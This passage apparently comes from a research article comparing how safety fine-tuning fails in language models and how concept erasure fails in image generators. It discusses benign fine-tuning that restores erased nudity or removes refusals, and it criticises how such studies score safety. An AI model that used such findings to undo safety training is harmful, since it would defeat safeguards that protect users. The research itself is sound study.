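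Adjusting the fine-tuning settings may help less in image generators than in language models. In the runs by Kim, Choi and colleagues, nudity returned well before the model had learned the cartoon style. If this order is the same at every learning rate, no choice of settings will let a user teach the model the style without first undoing the erasure.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Refusal training adds a response to a language model that can already do what the user asks. It doesn't try to remove the underlying ability, so the ability can be expected to remain. Concept erasure, by contrast, is supposed to remove an image generator's ability to produce the concept. A language model that stops refusing has lost only a trained response, but if an erased face returns, the erasure method has failed at its stated purpose.

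The fine-tuning data also differ, since Alpaca directly trains a language model to comply with requests, while nothing in a set of Pokémon pictures directly trains a generator to draw nudity. SPQR's results count against an indirect effect, in which captioned pictures restore a general tendency to draw whatever the prompt names, including the erased concept. Most erasures weakened more after fine-tuning with translated captions than with English ones, even though translated captions can teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 little about following prompts.

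Findings about where safety is lost don't transfer either. In language models, much of the evidence concerns the moment just before the first word of the answer, because every later word depends on how the answer starts. An image generator has no first word because it works on the whole picture at once, and most erasure methods act on cross-attention or on the image network as a whole. The nearest counterpart to a shallow change would be one confined to the early denoising steps, which settle the picture's layout. Researchers could test for this by running the erased model for the first ten steps and the fine-tuned model for the rest, then swapping the two. If the concept appeared only when the fine-tuned model went first, its return would depend on the early steps.

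Damage from fine-tuning can make an image generator look safer than it is and a language model look more dangerous. An image generator that produces only noise gets a perfect erasure score. Kim, Kwak and colleagues got their main figures by searching answers for stock refusal phrases and counting every other answer as harmful, so a language model that produces only gibberish gets the worst possible safety score. Cao and colleagues avoid this by putting incoherent answers in a separate category, and image studies could do the same with pictures that show nothing recognisable.
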